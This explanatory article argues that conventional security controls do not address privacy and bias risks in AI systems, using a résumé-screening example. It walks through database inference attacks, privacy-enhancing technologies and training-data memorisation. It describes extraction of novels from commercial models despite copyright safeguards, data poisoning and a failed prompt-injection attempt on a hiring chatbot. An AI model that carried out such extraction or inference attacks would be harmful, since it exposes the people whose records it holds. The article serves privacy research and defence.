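# Why access control, authentication and encryption do not address the privacy and bias risks of AI systems

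## What access control, authentication and encryption protect

Access control, authentication and encryption are the standard means of protecting data in a computer system. Access control enforces rules on what each user may do with each file, record or service. Authentication verifies the identity of a user or machine. Encryption encodes data so that only someone with the key can read it. Together, these controls determine who can reach stored data and whether they can read it.

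Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data carry two risks that access control, authentication and encryption largely do not address, because the harm can occur without a break-in, a stolen password or a lost key. A model can disclose facts about the people whose records it was trained on, even in reply to a question the user was allowed to ask. It can also treat groups unequally, for instance by scoring women below equally qualified men.

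### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually sort what they protect into three properties, confidentiality, integrity and availability, known as the CIA triad. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has more than a dozen definitions of confidentiality. One is the assurance that information does not reach "unauthorized persons, processes, or devices", whether in storage, during processing or in transit. InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, quotes a 2004 US federal standard that defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and a loss of availability as a disruption of access to information or its use.

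Confidentiality and integrity both depend on an earlier decision about who is authorised and what counts as improper. Once an employer has authorised its recruiters to see a model's answers, showing them an answer breaks no confidentiality rule, whatever the answer contains. The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability does not include fairness.

The triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability can be extended to machine-learning models. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*, which covers software with machine-learning components, recommends writing down requirements such as "nobody can extract the training images from the model" and treats this as a matter of confidentiality. That seems sensible, but the chapter also warns that developers cannot guarantee many such properties at the level of the model, and that some may not be realistic at all, so a team can state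 the requirement without having a control that enforces it.

### What each control checks, and when

Authentication comes first. NIST defines it as verifying the identity of a user, process or device, often before allowing access to a system's resources. The check happens at login, and the system then usually gives the user's browser a token that identifies the user on later requests. This assumes that whoever holds the password, phone or token owns the account. NIST (2025) finalised its current *Digital Identity Guidelines* in July 2025. They cover identity proofing (establishing that the person opening an account is who they claim to be), authentication, and federation, in which one organisation accepts another's login. All of these concern identity, not what the person does after logging in. IEEE's *Authentication* likewise separates establishing who is making a request from authorisation,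 which determines what they may do.

NIST's *access control* entry describes access control as "granting or denying specific requests" to use information or services. The catalogue of controls for US federal systems, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, distinguishes subjects, which are users or processes acting for them, from objects, such as files, records and devices. In the attribute-based version that Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) defined for federal agencies, decisions depend on attributes of the subject, the object and the requested operation, and sometimes on the circumstances. An employer could let recruiters in Leeds read applications for jobs in Leeds during office hours, but not download them.

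The system applies an access rule to a request before carrying it out, however detailed the rule. This assumes that an authorised user may have whatever a permitted request returns and will handle it properly afterwards. The NIST text reproduced in *AC-3 Access Enforcement* describes mandatory access control, a strict form in which a central policy binds every user. It notes that the policy stops at the edge of the system, and that keeping the restrictions in force beyond that point may take additional means.

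Encryption makes a stolen disk or an intercepted message useless to anyone without the key. It does not check who is using the key, or whether the people and programs that have it should. Most work on encrypted data also requires decrypting it first. Once a program has decrypted a set of files to search, sort or learn from them, encryption does not restrict what the program does with the contents.

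### One job application, from upload to score

Suppose an employer has 10,000 past job applications, each with a record of the recruiter's decision, and wants a model that screens new résumés. The employer encrypts the files and lets only logged-in recruiters query the model.

Training adjusts a model until its predictions fit a set of examples. In the simplest kind of scoring model, the program turns a résumé into numbers (1 if the applicant has a forklift licence, 0 if not, and so on), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability *p* that the employer would hire the person. It then compares *p* with the recorded decision *y*, which is 1 for a hire and 0 for a rejection, and changes each weight by η(*y* − *p*)*x*, where *x* is the résumé number that the weight multiplies and η is a small step size. If the model gave a licensed forklift driver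 a probability of 0.3, the employer hired the driver, and η is 0.1, the weight on the licence rises by 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07.

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine its outputs. Each job application used in training changes them slightly, and those changes would remain even if the employer later deleted all 10,000 files. Language models have billions of weights in many layers, and calculating each change takes more steps, but training changes their weights in the same basic way.

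Few employers would train a language model from scratch. They would more likely fine-tune one, which means taking a model that someone else has trained, usually on a huge amount of text, and training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. This employer fine-tunes a model on its 10,000 applications.

A query is one request to the finished model, and the output is what the model returns. Here the query is a new résumé, sometimes with a question from the recruiter, and the output is a score from 0 to 100 with a sentence or two of explanation.

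One of the 10,000 applications came from a woman who applied three years ago to be a warehouse supervisor. Her cover letter explained that an eight-month gap in her work history was for cancer treatment. The employer rejected her. When she uploaded the letter, encryption protected it in transit, and her browser authenticated the employer's site, so she was not sending it to an impostor. The employer stored the letter on an encrypted disk, and access control limited it to human resources staff. So far, all three controls have done what people expect of them.

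During training, a program logs in under its own account. Authentication confirms the account, access control confirms that it may read the folder, and the system decrypts the files. The program reads one woman's letter along with 9,999 others and updates the model's weights. None of these controls affects what the updated weights retain. The employer then saves the weights as a new file, encrypts it, and gives recruiters permission to query the model. The employer grants this permission separately, and the restriction on her letter does not carry over to the model.

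Some months later a recruiter logs in and submits a new résumé. The system authenticates the recruiter, checks that recruiters may query the model, and encrypts the reply. It does not check whether the reply reveals anything about the woman with the cover letter, or whether the new applicant, who also has an employment gap, lost fifteen points because the model learned from past decisions that people with gaps do not get hired. If illness or disability explains many of the gaps, that is a discrimination problem, and the security log will show nothing unusual.

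### The argument in five steps

The case that conventional controls do not address these risks goes as follows.

1. Conventional controls govern access to stored objects.
2. Training moves information from those objects into weights and outputs.
3. Permitted queries can reveal that information.
4. A permitted output can also be unfair.
5. So the controls can all work as designed while the harm occurs.

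Access control applies to AI models as well as to data, because a model is also a stored object and access rules govern who may query it. *Warning Signs* (Stalla-Bourdillon, Leong and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the Future of Privacy Forum and two software companies, lists limits on access to a model's output, along with detection of abuse, among the simplest and most effective defences. However, it adds in an endnote that access "means something different" in machine learning. Older data protection frameworks mostly traced harm back to a point of access, whereas a model may represent its training data long after training, so harm can follow without anyone touching the data. An access rule can shut out everyone except recruiters and cap how many queries each recruiter makes. It cannot distinguish an answer that discloses the woman's illness from one that does not, because the rule operates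 on the request and the disclosure is in the reply.

Permitted queries can reveal training data, but that possibility alone does not show how often this happens, to whom, or with how much effort. *Security and Privacy* describes several such attacks by academics but reports no known attacks by malicious actors in the wild. This is relevant to an employer deciding where to spend its security budget.

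An AI system can be unfair without an attacker or any disclosure of data. Access control, authentication and encryption are not sold as remedies for bias, but the point matters when someone offers a security certificate in answer to a question about discrimination.

### What the controls do prevent

The list is long, and an AI developer that neglected it would be in worse trouble than one that had never heard of privacy attacks on models. Access control and encryption keep outsiders from copying the 10,000 applications, which would expose every letter in full instead of whatever fragments a model might give away. They also protect the weights. According to *Security and Privacy*, attacks that recover training data usually work better for someone who can see a model's internals, and a thief with a private copy could presumably query it all day without leaving a log. (The protection covers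 the file more fully than what the model can do: with enough permitted queries, an outsider can train a passable imitation.)

Security controls also protect against tampering. An intruder who could rewrite the recorded hiring decisions could train the model to reject applicants of the intruder's choosing, and Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues mention deliberate discrimination against a group as one use of poisoned training data. Ordinary authentication and access rules on the database block this kind of intrusion. They do less against an attacker who submits false applications, since the public is supposed to be able to apply. Authentication, if implemented properly, also stops an outsider from posing as a recruiter.

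Paradox.ai makes a hiring chatbot called Olivia. Most McDonald's franchisees use it through a site named McHire to collect applicants' contact details and shift preferences and to give them a personality test. In *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, security researchers Carroll and Curry (2025) described spending a few hours examining it. They first tried to make Olivia misbehave by typing instructions into the chat, but this failed, as the bot seemed to stick to pre-set responses. Then they noticed a small login link for Paradox.ai staff, entered 123456 as both the username and the password, and gained administrator access to a test restaurant.

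The access control failure came after this authentication failure. When the site fetched a candidate's details, it sent a record number, which for the researchers' own test application was about 64,185,742. They lowered the number and received a stranger's details, because the server did not check whether their account was allowed to see that record. This common flaw is called an insecure direct object reference, the IDOR in their title. The reply included the applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, and a token for logging in as that applicant. A decent password would have kept the researchers out of the account, and a check on each record would have confined them to the test restaurant once they were in. Encrypting the database would probably have changed nothing, since the server would have decrypted the records for them.

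The scale is in dispute. Carroll and Curry wrote that they could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants. Paradox.ai's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) replied that the researchers had retrieved seven chat records, five of them with personal information, that nobody else had logged into the account since 2019, and that most of the chat records contained no personal information. If most records contained none, 64 million overstates the number of people at risk. The figure is close to the number of chat records, which suggests that it counts records rather than people. In both accounts, the researchers reported the problem on 30 June 2025 and the password stopped working within two hours.

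Paradox.ai passed audits against two security standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, in 2019. When Krebs on Security (2025) asked how it had passed, the company said it had not held its contractors to its internal standards at the time. The same investigation found that malware stole hundreds of mostly weak passwords from a Paradox.ai developer's device in June 2025, and that the developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the accounts of several Fortune 500 clients. Paradox.ai said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

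Similar lapses have continued since. In January 2026 a researcher alerted the maker of Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' questions to other companies' models, to a fault in its storage settings. Practically anyone could register as an "authenticated" user and read the stored conversations, some 300 million messages according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* reports that the researcher scanned 200 iOS apps for the same fault and found it in 103. In October 2026 the Cybernews research team found 17.6 million files from the AI platform 302.ai in a publicly accessible storage folder, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth.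 The team thought the exposure was probably accidental and saw no evidence that criminals had already found the files.

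## Why permitted answers can disclose private facts

The researchers who got into McHire read applicants' records directly. Someone can also work out what a record contains without opening it, using answers that the rules allow. Security specialists call this inference, as opposed to access, which means reading the record itself.

The problem was known by 1979, when *Data Security*, by Denning and Denning, sorted the safeguards inside a computer system into four kinds. These were access controls, encryption, flow controls, which restrict the copying of information from one file to another, and inference controls, which try to stop users of a statistical database from deducing individual values from totals and averages. Denning and Denning concluded that none of the four could solve the problems handled by the others. Access controls, they wrote, regulate access to stored objects "but not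 what happens to the information contained in these objects".

One example is a medical database that returns only counts. A questioner asks how many patients are male, aged 45 to 50, married, with two children, a Harvard law degree and a job as a bank vice-president. The answer is one, and the questioner knows a man called Fenwick who fits. The questioner then asks the same question with "took drugs for depression" added to the list. The answer is one if Fenwick took them and zero if he did not.

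### Two averages and one salary

An average over one person reveals that person's salary, so suppose a company's pay database answers only questions about groups of ten or more. A manager asks for the mean salary of the 20 people in a department and gets 50,000. One of them leaves. The manager asks again, and the mean for the remaining 19 is 49,000. If no other salary has changed, the manager can work out from the two answers that the person who left earned 69,000.

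- 20 × 50,000 = 1,000,000
- 19 × 49,000 = 931,000
- 1,000,000 − 931,000 = 69,000

The leaver earned 69,000. The rules allowed both queries, and neither named anyone. The calculation assumes that nobody else joined or got a rise between the two queries, which the manager would probably know. It also needs fairly exact figures. If the database had rounded both means to the nearest 1,000, the leaver could have earned anything from 49,500 to 88,500.

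The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork gives a medical example in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. One query counts the people in a database who have the sickle cell trait, and another counts those who have it and are not named X. Subtracting the second count from the first shows whether Mr X has the trait. Dwork adds that encrypting the data would be "of no help at all", because the disclosure comes from the database working correctly. Encryption is designed to keep eavesdroppers from learning anything, but here the attacker is a legitimate user who is supposed to learn something.

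Ordinary access control does not track what a system has already told people, so it cannot refuse the second query because of the answer to the first. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, pointed out that even the more sophisticated mechanisms of their day kept no history of information already given out. Dwork sees two problems with adding such a history. Checking each new query against all the earlier ones is computationally infeasible in general, and a refusal can itself reveal information. Suppose the highest salary among 20 people is 90,000, and someone then asks for the highest among 19 of them. If the system refuses only when the answer would expose the missing person's salary, a refusal reveals that this person earns 90,000.

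### The tracker attack

A minimum group size seems like the natural defence, and in 1979 Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed how little it achieves. They considered databases that refuse any query matching fewer than *k* of the *n* records, or more than *n* − *k*. (Without the upper limit, a questioner could ask about everyone except one person and subtract the answer from the total.)

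The example from Denning and colleagues has 12 university employees and *k* = 2. Dodd is the only female professor in the computer science department, so the system refuses a question about female computer science professors. But it answers a question about all women, whose salaries total $90,000, and one about all women who are not computer science professors, whose salaries total $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The description of the second group is called the tracker, and Denning and colleagues credit the technique to an earlier researcher, Schlörer.

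That tracker works only for Dodd. Denning and colleagues added a general tracker, which works for everyone in the database. Any description will do if it matches at least 2*k* and at most *n* − 2*k* records, and "male", which matches seven of the 12 employees, qualifies. The attack on Dodd then goes like this:

1. Ask for the total salary of the men ($104,000) and of everyone else ($90,000). The whole payroll is $194,000.
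2. Ask for the total salary of everyone who is male *or* a female computer science professor: $119,000.
3. Ask for the total salary of everyone who is not male *or* is a female computer science professor: $90,000.
4. Add the answers from steps 2 and 3, which gives $209,000. This counts every employee once and Dodd twice. Subtract the payroll, and $15,000 is left.

Every group in these questions is large enough to pass the rule. A general tracker is also not hard to find. Schlörer had calculated that, if all the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups will work as trackers, so a questioner could guess one. Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet made a definitive study of real databases. Raising *k* far enough to rule out trackers would leave the database almost useless for statistics, and some records would still be exposed. Denning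 and colleagues concluded that a database cannot keep complete secrecy while giving exact statistics on any group the user chooses.

The attack depends on users being free to choose the groups. A company that publishes one fixed table of mean salaries a year reveals much less, although comparing tables from before and after someone leaves can still disclose something about that person's salary. Many recruitment systems give users something closer to free choice. A dashboard that lets recruiters filter 10,000 applications by job, location, experience and employment gap, and shows a count each time, is a statistical database of the kind that Denning and colleagues attacked.

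### Reconstructing records from inexact answers

The other natural defence is to make the answers slightly wrong. Adding a new random error to each answer fails if someone repeats the same question, because the errors average out. But how much error would be enough against someone who asks many different questions?

*Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database as a list of *n* bits, one for each person. In the résumé example, *n* is 10,000 and each bit could record whether an application mentions a health condition. A query can select any set of applications, and the database returns the number whose bit is 1, with an error of at most *E*.

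Dwork sets out a brute-force attack on this model. The attacker asks about every possible set of applications, then searches for any list of 10,000 bits that agrees with all the answers to within *E*. The true list agrees, so the search must find a list, and any list it finds is close to the true one. The applications whose true bit is 0 have a true count of zero, so the database's answer for that set was at most *E*. The attacker's list must match that answer to within *E*, so it has at most 2*E* wrong bits there. By the same reasoning, it has at most 2*E* wrong bits among the applications whose true bit is 1, and so at most 4*E* in all. With errors of up to 24 in every count, the attacker would get at least 9,904 of the 10,000 applications right.

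Nobody can ask 2<sup>10,000</sup> questions, so the brute-force version mainly shows how much information the answers contain. The more practical result needs only about *n* log² *n* randomly chosen questions, provided that the errors are much smaller than √*n*, which is 100 for this database. Dwork explains that this threshold matters because statisticians would like the error added for privacy to be smaller than the sampling error. If the people in the database are a random sample, chance already makes a count vary by roughly √*n*.

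The attack works only if the attacker can ask about arbitrary sets, asks a great many questions, and gets answers with small errors. Dwork reports that when the number of questions is well below the number of people, errors smaller than √*n* can be enough to protect people's data. So the result does not mean that every published statistic exposes someone.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to real statistics. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) reports that researchers at the US Census Bureau claimed they could rebuild individual records from the tables published after the 2010 census, match them to an outside file with names, and reidentify 179 million people, about 58% of the population. Muralidhar objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each giving different identities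 to the records. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) presents the Bureau's work, and a Bureau policy allowed journal editors and referees to check the calculations on the confidential data. Muralidhar's objection suggests a sensible test for any attack of this kind, which is whether only one set of records fits the answers. The attack in the salary example passes this test because only 69,000 fits.

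Some inferences about a person do not depend on that person's record. Dwork gives the example of someone who knows that Alan Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Turing's height from a database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women, even though Turing is not in it. The only way to prevent this is not to publish the average. Dwork therefore proposes the narrower aim of limiting the extra risk that people run by having their record included. This is the starting point of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the results.

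### Input privacy and output privacy

Newer techniques, usually called privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), let computers work on data they cannot read. They have two aims. Input privacy prevents whoever runs a computation from seeing the input data or working it out from the process, for instance by timing it. Output privacy limits what the result reveals about that data. The UN's *Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023) separates the people who supply the data, those who compute on it and those who receive the result. Input privacy mostly protects the data from those who compute on it, and output privacy protects it from those who receive the result.

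The manager in the salary example received results. No failure of input privacy took place.

The UK government's *Cost-benefit awareness tool* classifies homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and hardware enclaves as input privacy techniques, and differential privacy and synthetic data as output privacy techniques.

**Homomorphic encryption** allows computation on data that stays encrypted. The company encrypts its 20 salaries and sends them to a cloud provider. The provider combines the encrypted values to produce an encrypted total, which the company decrypts with its private key to get 1,000,000. This hides the salaries and the total from the provider and from anyone who breaks into its servers. It does not hide them from the holder of the private key, which matters when several companies encrypt their data under one key. Homomorphic encryption is also slow. In its 2023 guidance,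 *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), put the fully general form at several thousand times slower than ordinary computation, though it expected the gap to narrow.

**Secure multi-party computation** lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The usual method splits each number into random shares that add up to it. A salary of 69,000 might become 412,300, −158,700 and −184,600, with one share going to each of three servers. Each server adds up its shares for all 20 people, and the three subtotals add up to 1,000,000. No server receives an actual salary, although the three servers' operators could reconstruct every salary if they colluded. Addition is fast, but multiplication requires the servers to exchange messages. The UN handbook, whose figures seem to date from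 around 2018, reports database queries running up to 10,000 times slower.

**Secure hardware enclaves**, also called trusted execution environments, are sealed-off areas of a processor. The data arrives encrypted, and the chip decrypts it only inside the enclave, where the operating system and other programs cannot read it. This hides the salaries from the cloud provider's software and, if the design holds up, from its staff. The owner of the data has to trust the chip, and attackers may learn something from running times or power use. The enclave does not limit what its program sends out.

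**Federated learning** trains a model without collecting the data in one place. Suppose each of the employer's branches keeps its own job applications. A coordinator sends every branch the current model, each branch trains it on its own applications, and the branches send back only the changes to the weights. The coordinator averages the changes and starts another round. This hides the applications from the coordinator and the other branches.

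The changes can still disclose a good deal, because each branch calculates them from the applications. In the simple scoring model, training changes each weight by η(*y* − *p*)*x*. Suppose a small branch has one new application, from someone with supervisory experience and a gap in their work history, and rejects it. If the model had given the applicant a probability of 0.4 and η is 0.1, the weights for those two features each change by 0.1 × (0 − 0.4) × 1 = −0.04. All the other weights stay the same, since *x* is 0 for features the applicant lacks. The coordinator can tell from which weights changed that the applicant had supervisory experience and a gap in their work history, and from the minus sign that the branch rejected them. Individual applications are harder to identify when a round includes hundreds of them or the model is larger. The ICO suggests multi-party computation for this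 stage, so that the coordinator sees only the combined change, but everyone who uses the finished model still receives its answers.

### The same function gives the same answer

Homomorphic encryption works correctly when decrypting the result of the encrypted calculation gives *f*(*x*), where *x* is the data and *f* is the calculation, such as taking a mean. The ICO's *Homomorphic encryption (HE)* describes the output as identical to what the same computation would have produced on unencrypted data. The method therefore cannot stop inference, because anyone who sees *f*(*x*) can draw the same conclusions from it, however it was calculated. If the company calculates both mean salaries under encryption, they still come out as 50,000 and 49,000, which reveals that the leaver earned 69,000. The ICO warns that fully homomorphic encryption does not protect against differencing attacks like this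 one, or against recovery of a dataset through many queries.

The usual security definition for multi-party computation requires that nobody learn anything beyond the output and what can be inferred from it. *Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) explains that the protocol therefore can neither prevent nor reduce leakage that follows from the public output. Cryptographers commonly call this "acceptable leakage", a slightly misleading term because the protocol does not check whether anyone would accept it. *Scalable Information-Flow Analysis of Secure Three-Party Affine Computations* (2019) extends the analysis to outsourced computation and trusted hardware.

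How much an answer discloses depends on the calculation. In *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022) measured how far seeing an average salary reduces an attacker's uncertainty about one person's pay. Their work was prompted by studies of the gender pay gap in Boston that used secure computation. With two participants there is no protection, because each can subtract their own salary from the total to get the other's. With at least five people in the average besides the target and the attacker, uncertainty fell by less than 5%, and with 24 it fell by about 1%. A single average over a reasonable group therefore discloses very little about a typical member, though it would disclose more about somebody paid ten times as much as the rest. Repeating the calculation with overlapping participants discloses more, and Baccarini and colleagues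 found the best protection when half of the group had changed. In the salary example, only the leaver has changed, so the second average discloses that person's exact salary.

The parties can avoid this in two ways, both of which change what the recipients get. They can agree to compute a different function, such as a mean with random error added, so that the error protects the output while encryption protects the inputs. Or they can refuse to run a calculation. The UN handbook notes that multi-party computation may be able to enforce such rules during the computation, so a data owner could block the second average, provided someone first noticed that it was dangerous.

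### What the tools are good for

Vendors and security writers present these methods as privacy protection. BLOG@CACM's *Strengthening Security Throughout the ML/AI Lifecycle*, by the security researcher Alex Vakulov, recommends homomorphic encryption, masking and access control to protect the data used in machine learning. It separately suggests limiting the number of requests and adding slight noise to outputs. Homomorphic encryption keeps data encrypted even while a computer works on it, but a privacy problem remains because permitted answers can still disclose private facts.

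These tools still protect against a risk that conventional controls miss. Ordinarily, a company that wants a cloud provider to analyse its files has to let the provider's machines decrypt them, and then trust the provider. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) argues that, as the tools mature, service providers will find it harder to claim that they need a copy of the data. That would be a large improvement for the 10,000 job applicants, because their letters would no longer be stored in readable form on someone else's servers. For hospitals that want to pool records, or competitors that want to compare prices, this protection may decide whether the project happens.

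The regulators and statisticians who promote these tools acknowledge their limits. The UN handbook's summary warns that protecting data during computation is effective only if there is also protection against what people can learn from the output. The ICO's *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?* tells organisations not to regard privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) as a "silver bullet" and suggests combining input and output protection where possible.

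The employer could use homomorphic encryption or an enclave to keep the applications from the cloud company that trains its screening model. The recruiters would still receive the same answers from the model.

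## How a trained model retains its training data

What the recruiters can get out of the screening model depends on what its weights retain from training. Memorisation means that the weights retain information about particular training examples. Extraction means getting the model to output one of those examples word for word, or nearly so. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. Text can be extracted only if the model has memorised it, but a model may have memorised a good deal that nobody has managed to extract.

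### Measuring memorisation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The most common test takes 100 tokens of training data, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix, about 37 words) and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard method, both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models. In most of these tests, the program picks the most probable token at each step, so the result is the same every time.

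The yes-or-no result does not show how likely a program that picks tokens at random, according to their probabilities, is to produce a passage. That likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens. If each of the 50 correct tokens has a probability of 0.99, the program will produce the passage in about 60% of tries. If each has a probability of 0.9, it will do so in about 0.5% of tries. Both passages pass the test. A passage can also fail because of one token. If 49 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.4, just behind a rival with 0.5, the passage fails the test, although it would appear in about a quarter of random tries.

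Probabilistic extraction instead measures how many tries someone would need to extract a passage. If one try succeeds with probability *q*, then at least one of *n* tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting formula, which it credits to Hayes and colleagues. To succeed with probability *p*, someone needs at least log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*) tries. For the passage with a 0.5% chance, about 580 tries give a 95% chance of seeing it. This is a much better measure of the risk from a patient user, but calculating *q* directly requires the model's token probabilities, which companies often do not reveal. The result also applies only to a particular prefix, and text that does not come out after one prefix may come out after another.

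Counterfactual memorisation does not depend on a prompt. It is the difference that an example makes to the model's performance on that same example. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, gives the definition, which comes from earlier research:

mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*)

The averages cover many training runs, each on a random part of the data. The simple scoring model from the hiring example shows how a model can retain data from one person. Suppose one of its features is 1 if a cover letter mentions cancer treatment, and only one woman's letter out of the 10,000 does. Suppose also that this feature's weight starts at zero and the rest of her application gives her a probability of 0.5. The employer rejected her, so with η at 0.1 the first pass through the data changes the weight by 0.1 × (0 − 0.5)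 × 1 = −0.05. After ten passes, if the other weights stay the same, it reaches about −0.45. The model converts a total *t* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>), so her probability falls from 0.5 to 0.39.

If the employer had left her application out of the training data, the weight would still be zero, and the model would give the recorded decision, a rejection, a probability of 0.5. With her application included, that probability is 0.61. Her application's counterfactual memorisation is the difference, 0.11.

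The measure takes a lot of computation because it requires training many models. It also understates how much a model retains of repeated text. If the employer had stored two copies of her letter and left out only one, the other would still have changed the weight in the same direction. A high value also does not show that an outsider could extract anything from the model.

*TRAP* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive comparison for fine-tuned models. The method splits the data in half, fine-tunes one model on each half, and uses each model as the reference for the other. It also measures memorisation on sensitive words, such as a name or a diagnosis, instead of the whole document. This seems right for cover letters, because they are mostly stock phrases that any model would predict well.

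An employer can also plant a made-up secret in the training data and test whether the model retains it. Suppose it adds a fake application containing a random six-digit reference number, trains the model, and ranks all million possible numbers from most to least probable according to the model. Savine describes a score called exposure, which is log₂ of the number of possibilities minus log₂ of the secret's rank. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 19.9. If it ranks in the middle, as it would on average if the model had learned nothing about it, its exposure is 1.

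Most of these tests look for exact words, so they can miss information that a model reveals in paraphrase. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that training information can remain recoverable even when a model cannot reproduce the text exactly. It adds that how much a model memorises word for word does not necessarily predict what people can find out by asking ordinary questions. For example, a recruiter could learn from a model that an applicant had cancer even if the model never repeated her exact words.

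### Why training keeps particular examples

Training a language model means raising the probability it gives to each next token in the training data. Savine points out that, in theory, the best solution is to memorise the next token after every prefix in that data. The amount of text normally prevents this, so a model has to rely mostly on patterns that many documents share, and what it retains of any one document varies.

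A model retains more of a text when it trains on that text repeatedly. Each copy of a letter changes the weights in roughly the same direction, which is why developers remove duplicates before training. Several passes through the data have a similar effect. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, by Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), fine-tuning took 10 to 25 passes, depending on the dataset. So a model may train 25 times on a letter that appears only once in the employer's files.

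Larger models also tend to reproduce more of their training data. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested six models with the same design and training data. The smallest, with 160 million weights, reproduced 2.7% of a set of personal details exactly, and the largest, with 6.9 billion, reproduced 13.6%. Longer prompts and rare or unique text can also raise measured memorisation, according to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026).

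Both rare and repeated text are at risk of being retained. Rare text is at risk because the model has no similar examples from which to learn a shared pattern. In the scoring model, for example, only one woman's application affects the weight on cancer treatment.

Some of this retention may be necessary for accuracy, as the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman has argued. The employer has made only one past decision about a letter that mentions cancer treatment. If another applicant mentions it next year, a model that discarded that decision as noise would have no evidence of how the employer treats such applicants. One such applicant in 10,000 hardly affects overall accuracy, but a large set of applications includes many people who are each unusual in some way, and a model that ignored all of them would make noticeably more mistakes.

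This argument has two limits. Accuracy here means predicting the employer's decisions, and the employer may have been wrong to reject her. The argument also justifies retaining only the link between an unusual feature and a decision, not her phone number or the wording of her letter. A language model trained to predict every token of the letters cannot make that distinction, because the phone number is as much a training target as the rest.

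### Novels from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 novels from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that a model reproduced in order and nearly word for word, counting only passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, recall was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. Safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text failed in some cases.

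Most of the experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. Even these results come from an unrepresentative sample of novels, because Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that another model had memorised heavily in an earlier study. The results can't be used to rank the four models, because each ran with different settings.

These figures are also lower bounds, since a more laborious version of the experiment recovered more. Even GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words. As a check, the researchers included a novel published on 31 July 2025, after developers had finished collecting training data for all four models, and recovered none of it.

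### When repeated text proves memorisation

A chatbot can repeat a passage from its training data without having memorized it, because chatbots will usually repeat text when a user types it and asks them to. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an open model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct. The model exactly copied 70.1% of the passages from its training data and 70.6% of the passages that were not in it. Anyone who tested only the training passages could have mistaken the 70.1% for extraction.

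Predictable text causes a less obvious version of the same problem, because a good language model can often complete a short phrase it has not seen. Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of the same model on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. With 50-token continuations, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, which turned out to be text that had been in the training data.

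The remedy is to set the threshold using text kept out of training. Suppose the employer sets aside 500 application letters at random before training, then calculates the probability that the finished model assigns to a passage from each. To limit false alarms to about 1%, the employer uses the fifth-highest of these 500 probabilities as the threshold. It then treats a passage from a training letter as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than that. The 1% limit holds if the employer chose the held-out letters in the same way as the training letters and nobody trained the model on near-copies of them. A passage below the threshold may still have been memorised, since the test limits only false alarms.

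This changes how to read several earlier results. The original definition of extraction for language models, from 2021, counted any text that some prompt could produce. Because a prompt such as "repeat the following sentence" would satisfy that definition, the researchers used only short prompts. A 2024 study counted a quotation as memorised if a shorter prompt could produce it, and a famous line from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky met that test. After slightly loosening the test, Cooper and colleagues got the same result with something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended. The method therefore could not show that the model had memorised the Gretzky line, though it may well have.

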